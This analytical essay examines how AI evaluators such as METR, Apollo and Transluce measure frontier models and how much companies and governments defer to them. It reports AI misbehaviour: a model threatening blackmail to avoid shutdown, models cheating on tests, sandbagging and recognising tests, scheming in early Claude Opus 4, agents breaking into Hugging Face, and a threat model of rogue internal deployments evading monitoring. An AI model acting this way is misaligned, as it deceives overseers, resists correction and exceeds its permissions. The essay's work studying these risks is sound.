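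As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula:

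log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, which gives a time horizon of t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles:

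| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours but an 80% horizon of one hour. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the one-hour figure. A hacker who can keep trying might accept a 20% success rate, because five independent attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice, repeated attempts help less than this calculation suggests. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

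### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. About a month later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

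Models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's update of November 20, 2026, which added much longer tasks. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold each year.

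The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

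Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Cheating can also change the estimate. METR first put GPT-5.4's horizon at about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 when reviewers disallowed successes that exploited flaws in the tests. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

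AI evaluators have no common standard like the roentgen, which could give the same reading in every laboratory. AISI has its own time horizon for hacking tasks, which requires 80% success and limits models to 2.5 million tokens, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Nobody can convert an AISI hour into a METR hour. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, describes the results as summaries specific to each set of tasks. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the differences between British and American government tests.

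### What the hours leave out

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, unlike most office work. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. Its November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still improved over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

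Inside OpenAI, the gap between tests and real work is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates imply a time horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do.

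The comparison is not quite fair to METR. METR measures a task's length by the hours a capable newcomer would need, and someone who already knows the project would finish sooner. OpenAI also estimated both the length of its tasks and the success rate. These differences probably explain some, but not all, of the gap. The gap is a serious problem for anyone using the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers. It matters less for hacking, where an attacker also has a clear goal and can tell at once whether an attack worked.

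### No equivalent of the dial painters

Nobody has linked the time horizon to harm as researchers linked radiation dose to injury. Even the small study behind the 1941 radium limit compared measured exposures with known injuries. A similar study of AI would need many incidents involving models whose abilities evaluators had measured, and good records of how people were using those models. Far too few incidents have occurred, though there was one during AISI's own testing. People also give the most capable models more tools and more freedom, so a simple comparison would confuse a model's ability with its opportunities to cause damage. For the worst harms, such as an engineered epidemic, the evidence would arrive too late to prevent them.

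The best substitute for measuring deaths directly is an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure using the internet, and 20 of another 100 do so with a model's help. The model has doubled the success rate. To estimate deaths, evaluators would also need to know how many people want to make a weapon, at how many other steps they could fail, and how often the police would stop them. Evaluators can measure the change in success rate, but they have to guess how criminals and governments would behave.

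AI evaluation is therefore at roughly the stage radiation protection had reached in 1928, when it had a unit of radiation but no dose limit. Evaluators are somewhat further behind, though, because doctors in 1928 already knew that X-rays injured people and could see the injuries.

### Companies set the thresholds for their own models

AI companies, rather than evaluators, set most of the limits. They write capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards. METR's staff helped devise this kind of policy in 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds, which each company chose for itself.

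Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model rated "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI would then need safeguards in place before release. The framework was meant to prevent severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not specify an acceptable probability of such harm. Google DeepMind also described its "critical capability levels" in words. Two honest evaluators with the same test results could disagree about whether a model had reached such a threshold, for example about whether its help was "meaningful".

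Anthropic's 2025 policy put a number on one of its thresholds. It called for stronger safeguards if AI caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning that two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 pace, happened in one. The company based this number on the historical pace of progress and did not calculate how much danger a doubling would create.

METR has since studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but the interval includes much smaller accelerations, and METR's comparison period differs from the one in the 2025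 policy. Anthropic, not METR, decides whether the policy now requires action.

The ACGIH lost credibility partly because it let companies draft limits for their own products. AI companies also set their own limits, but they do so openly, and nobody presents their thresholds as the work of independent scientists. Still, an evaluator who reports that a model is below a threshold may appear to endorse that threshold, even though the company chose how much danger to accept.

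AISI has argued that governments should have a significant role in setting thresholds, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed at Seoul. By late 2024 the institute had begun to identify its own thresholds and planned to decide in advance which test results would exceed them. That would make its work more like the ICRP's, though companies would still be free to ignore it.

### Lawmakers count arithmetic

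Legislators chose an easier quantity to measure, the computation used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law of 2025 applies to models above 10²⁶ and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

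A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) and each token of training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model would be well over the European threshold but at about a third of California's.

None of these numbers came from a study of harm. European negotiators chose theirs in late 2023 to cover the most advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4. The American figure comes from an order President Joe Biden issued that October, when no known model exceeded it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators kept the number.

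| Threshold | Who chose it | Basis | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" in biology (2025) | OpenAI | Judgment about a path to mass harm | Safeguards before release |
| "Dramatic acceleration" (2025) | Anthropic | Past pace of AI progress | Stronger safeguards |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU legislators | Size of the leading models in 2023 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| 10²⁶ operations | Biden administration, then state legislators | Just above the largest models of 2023 | Published safety plans and incident reports |

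A computing threshold is useful because a developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, and the model cannot change that figure by cheating on a test. But training computation is a poor guide to danger, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it, and a model can also improve by using more computation after training. AISI used training computation to help choose which systems to test, and conceded that this could miss risky ones.

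The legal thresholds also differ from a dose limit in that they determine which developers must follow the rules, not how dangerous a model may be. California requires large developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but it lets them choose those thresholds themselves.

### Chimpanzees and blackmail

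In July 2025 researchers at AISI, which itself tests AI models, published a critique of scheming evaluations. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they found that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and overstated their findings. They compared the field to 1970s research in which scientists eager to talk to apes read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

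The best-known scheming test came from Anthropic that May. Researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the team had kept removing harmless options until the harmful one looked best. If a model proposed emailing the chief executive, for instance, they added that the chief executive was on a plane.

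The testers replied that they were looking for the worst a model might do and had made this clear. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected to his work being grouped with weaker studies, and AISI had in fact credited one of his studies with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, thought the criticisms applied less broadly than a quick reading suggested. He agreed that the field needed better experimental design but also wanted to keep faster, looser exploration because models change quickly.

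The testers are right that a single case can reveal a danger nobody had considered, but it cannot show how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use, which anyone setting a limit would need to know. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, wanted researchers to ask how likely the behavior is and what makes it more likely. Tests for things other than scheming also had weaknesses. A review of 445 AI tests, by researchers at Oxford, AISI and elsewhere, found that they often lacked a definition of what they were measuring.

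The dispute soon became political when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used the critique to argue that the tests were designed to grab headlines. But the critique took the risks seriously and for that reason called for more rigorous research.

### Models that recognize a test

Radium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. A model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately scoring badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. It could also behave well during a test and badly afterward.

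Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it was clear from the setup that high scores might lead the developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But its written reasoning showed clear signs that it recognized an alignment test in 52% of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases without that threat.

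The high scores on this test are reassuring, since the model evidently did not hide what it knew. They are weaker evidence of how it would behave when it saw no sign of a test. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but as a model gets better at understanding its situation, it will probably also get better at spotting how the tests differ from real use. A competent model should notice when a situation is contrived, so recognizing a test is not always a sign of deceit.

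In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Evaluators depend on some of the same properties. Apollo found the signs of recognition by reading GPT-5.5's reasoning and could not have found them from the test scores alone.

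## How much weight AI evaluators carry

AI evaluators generally have no legal right to see an unreleased model or question the people who built it, so what they find out depends on what each company agrees to show them. Apollo Research, for example, could read GPT-5.5's reasoning only because OpenAI allowed it to. Companies have become much more open since 2023, and in late 2026 two agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices.

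### From informal tests to the Frontier Risk Report

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center to check whether the model could act dangerously on its own. The team, which later became METR, could not train the model further, which might have brought out hidden abilities, and it never had the final version. Its members worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had made no formal promise to consider their findings before release. METR later said that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations and tried to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the AI companies and would warn the public of anything alarming.

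Lauriston Taylor's radiation committee probably benefited from a similar confusion in the 1930s, when hospitals could mistake the committee's handbooks for government regulations. METR gave up the advantage of being mistaken for a government body.

Outside tests became more common. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI arranged assessments of how long the model could work on its own, whether it would scheme or deceive, and whether it could help with laboratory work or hacking. These tests covered one model at a time, before its release, but a company's own staff may use a more capable model for months before the public hears of it.

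METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

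The companies could not veto METR's public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Each could still remove or anonymize its own private information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot at any time before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not tell anyone. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and dropped out.

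METR needs good relations with the companies to keep its access, so it was slow to contest redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between them. Readers therefore cannot tell from its report which company is the most careless. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It disclosed these concessions, which were far smaller than those the ACGIH had made to the chemical companies.

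### Agreeing with the conclusion, doubting the evidence

METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on its own risks. In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was low.

Later reviews were more critical. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research.

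The pattern recurred in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. Anthropic had already raised this rating from "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. The three METR researchers thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

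If the models are safe mainly because they lack certain capabilities, the low rating will last only until they gain them. The time horizons METR measures are growing so fast that a judgment about July's models is little guide to next summer's. The doubt about methods is more serious, because a test that might give the same result whether or not the danger was present is weak evidence of safety. The apparent good health of X-ray workers in the 1920s was weak evidence for the same reason.

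Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, but it contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

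For a much deeper study of the speedup in Anthropic's research, published in November, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy, so METR and Anthropic disagreed about a specific limit.

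Readers had little way to judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that revealing what was driving the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

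That is a reasonable argument, but McCandlish acknowledged that the same details were commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable. In October, METR had seen only a report, and Anthropic had redacted nothing. In November, METR had seen much more but could publish much less of its evidence. The deeper access improved METR's judgment but made that judgment harder for anyone else to check.

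### The White House Accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he called for slower AI progress and promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. Public concern was already high because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

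Later that month President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of control over advanced AI. Under the third, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

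The Accord is voluntary. It names no auditor, prescribes no common method and sets no penalty for a company that does nothing. A company could apparently satisfy it by hiring a consultant for a brief review and choosing what the consultant sees. The Accord lets the industry keep regulating itself, and Trump had recently praised the industry for its "tremendous self-policing".

The Accord still gave evaluators a public commitment they could hold companies to, which they had lacked before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its new program to the Accord. But the government endorsed outside evaluation in general, not any particular evaluator. The Bureau of Standards did much more for the radiation committee by printing the committee's advice under the Bureau's name.

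### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangements for outside evaluators on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, began in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

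Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in general, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of these designs because evaluators may also work with its competitors. For the same reason, METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

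OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

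Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. The table compares both with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
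| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Trade secrets and other non-public information |
| Veto over the whole report | No | No | No, but no results on internal-only models |

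All three can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will see them in full.

Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish what it finds. This is a serious restriction, because a company's strongest model is often one it has not released. Apollo can use what an OpenAI employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumor, but it also limits the use of the interviews most likely to matter, in which an employee knows something the company would prefer not to confirm. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

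OpenAI also reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Any company would do this before giving outsiders access to confidential information, but AI evaluators do not yet have the control over their own membership that the international radiation committee won in 1934.

### Who pays

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It does accept free access to models, which it also needs for its own research. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. The main risk to both organizations' independence is that a company might not invite them back.

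Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

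A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements for evaluators and specified that they should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a finding that a leading model was unsafe could hurt that business. Funding evaluators through donations avoids this conflict, although small nonprofits could not easily raise a comparable sum.

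### Was this what Altman promised?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what staff are worried about. She suggested that access limited to approved colleagues, without Slack, would hardly be like an employee's.

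Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no investigation is independent if its subject has the final say over much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's description of the assessment terms matches what the assessors have published. Zvi objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

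Staff may also be reluctant to talk freely to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

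OpenAI replied that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with them, said they would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

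OpenAI's new program greatly expands outside scrutiny compared with its earlier practice. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had six days on site, at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Apollo's six people will have four months, or roughly 500 working days between them. But the critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both chief executives described.

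### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them, but doesn't require outside testers. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to internal testing. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

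Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators. The code therefore gives developers a strong reason to hire evaluators, though it does not give the evaluators any power over a release.

California's 2025 law requires less. Large developers must publish their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. In 2024 the legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the California law.

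### Has a finding changed a release?

In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. The case doesn't clearly show deference, because Anthropic's own tests had shown related problems in the same early version, and it might have made the changes without Apollo's advice.

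Evaluators have also prompted repairs. In 2025, US government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of it, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. Any company would want to fix such flaws, and these took little time to fix, so the case mostly shows that OpenAI believed the testers when they showed it how the attack worked.

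METR's criticism has changed what Anthropic writes. For two of Anthropic's reports in early 2026, METR reviewed both the original and a revised draft, and expected the company to update the public version to match the revision. METR (2026) described this arrangement for a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had already released the model, and the revisions did not lead the company to withdraw or restrict it.

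A more costly delay came from inside Anthropic, which had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In a reply reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the company had been waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. He presented the delay as Anthropic's own choice and did not mention an outside evaluator. It shows that an AI company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, which makes it more notable that no evaluator is publicly known to have caused such a delay.

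Evaluators may have some influence that the public never sees. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement might persuade a company to postpone a model and never be able to tell anyone. Companies also have an interest in making a forced change look voluntary. Hidden influence may make models safer, but it does little for an evaluator's public standing.

Anthropic likens its proposed evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation at the University of Wyoming, thinks the comparison fails. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she told CNBC that bank regulators can order a bank to stop a line of business, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. The evaluators could only investigate and report. She thought that if a company chose its evaluators, controlled what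 they saw and could ignore their conclusions, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

She is right about the powers, and she also pointed out that bank examiners have missed major failures and grown too close to the banks. But the ICRP had no power to close a hospital either. The more telling difference is that governments could look to the ICRP for a limit to write into law, whereas evaluators mostly report how a model compares with a threshold its developer chose.

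### Four tests of deference

Companies sometimes fix flaws, retrain models and revise reports when evaluators recommend it, even though nobody compels them to. The record is limited because METR has usually endorsed Anthropic's overall ratings, and in those cases Anthropic had nothing to comply with. Judged by voluntary compliance, evaluators have moderate standing with the companies that invite them in, and there is little evidence about the others.

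Regulators have copied procedures from AI evaluators, but no safety limits. California required the kind of safety policy that METR's staff had helped devise, but evaluators had no agreed threshold to offer the state. The European code goes further by creating a role for evaluators, much as Euratom's standards created a demand for radiation experts, but the company and the regulator still decide how much weight to give the evaluators' findings.

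No court is known to have treated an evaluator's judgment as the standard of care. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The judge in that case could use the outside investigation of the attack as evidence of what happened. But to treat evaluators' advice as the standard of care, a court would have to accept that a reasonable company follows it, and the evaluators have not agreed on what to advise.

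The evaluators have no clear example of anyone following them when doing so was burdensome, which is the hardest test of deference. Anthropic's early warning threshold may provide one. METR thinks the company plausibly crossed it by July, and McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own view of whether it had, along with new safety measures. If Anthropic accepts METR's reading and slows its work or adds expensive safeguards as a result, it will have passed that test. Most of the evidence that could settle a disagreement is in the passages Anthropic redacted.

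## What earned deference, and what AI evaluators would need

The committees that wrote limits for radiation, workplace chemicals and radio waves had no more power over hospitals, factories and phone companies than AI evaluators have over Anthropic or OpenAI. Comparing these committees can help explain what the evaluators lack, but there are more possible causes of deference than cases to test them on. All of the committees also won at least some deference, so the comparison leaves out any that governments ignored from the start. The comparison is most useful for ruling out explanations. A condition is not necessary for deference if governments followed a body that did not meet it, and it is not sufficient if a body met it and lost its standing anyway.

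| | ICRP and NCRP (radiation) | ACGIH (chemicals) | ICNIRP (radio waves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limits | 1934 | 1946 | 1998 |
| Unit | Roentgen, agreed in 1928 | Parts per million, already in use | Watts per kilogram of tissue |
| Visible harm | Radiologists burned and killed | Workers poisoned, employers mostly unharmed | Overheating, only well above the limits |
| Members | ICRP chose its own from 1934; agencies and companies had seats on the NCRP | Association members; company staff drafted limits from 1970 | Sitting members elect new ones |
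| Money | Governments, some industry, a foundation, royalties | Small association budget, unpaid members | Public and non-commercial bodies |
| Tightening | Workers' limit cut from about 500 to 20 mSv a year | Often late, stricter in recent decades | Whole-body limit unchanged |
| Enforcement | Left to governments | Left to governments and employers | Left to governments |
| Regulators' expertise | Strong in the US, weaker in many countries | Weak at OSHA in 1971 | Varied |
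| Official partner | National measurement laboratories | Health agencies, through its members | WHO and ILO |
| Result | Basis of law in most countries | Basis of US law in 1971; courts blocked the update; professionals still use it | Used in more than 50 countries, with public opposition |

### Numbers that governments could use

A numerical limit seems to need an agreed unit. The radiation committees could not have written the first dose limit without the roentgen, which came six years earlier. Investigators in the South African gold mines had done something similar for dust. As Paustenbach (2011) recounts, they monitored miners' lungs with chest X-rays and measured the dust with an instrument called a konimeter. The results led to a limit of 8.5 million particles per cubic foot of air in 1916.

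The ACGIH always had an agreed unit, parts per million, but its standing fell anyway. The radiation rules of 1928 gave practical advice without any dose limit. AI evaluators have no agreed unit, but they may win deference for practical rules before they can win it for numerical limits.

Each body also had a finished set of limits when a government had to act. Euratom took the ICRP's in 1959, OSHA took the ACGIH's in 1971, and the Council of the European Union took ICNIRP's in 1999. The choice of cases partly guarantees that they all meet this condition, because a committee that never finished a list would not be among them.

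OSHA is the best evidence that regulators defer when they lack expertise, since it needed hundreds of limits at once and could not derive them itself. West Germany also adopted the ACGIH's values in the 1950s, before its own authorities had reviewed the evidence behind them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is evidence against this explanation, because it had its own radiation scientists and still took its limits from the NCRP. However, some of those scientists also sat on the NCRP, so the agency was partly deferring to its own staff. Regulators may start deferring because they lack expertise, but they can continue to defer once they have it.

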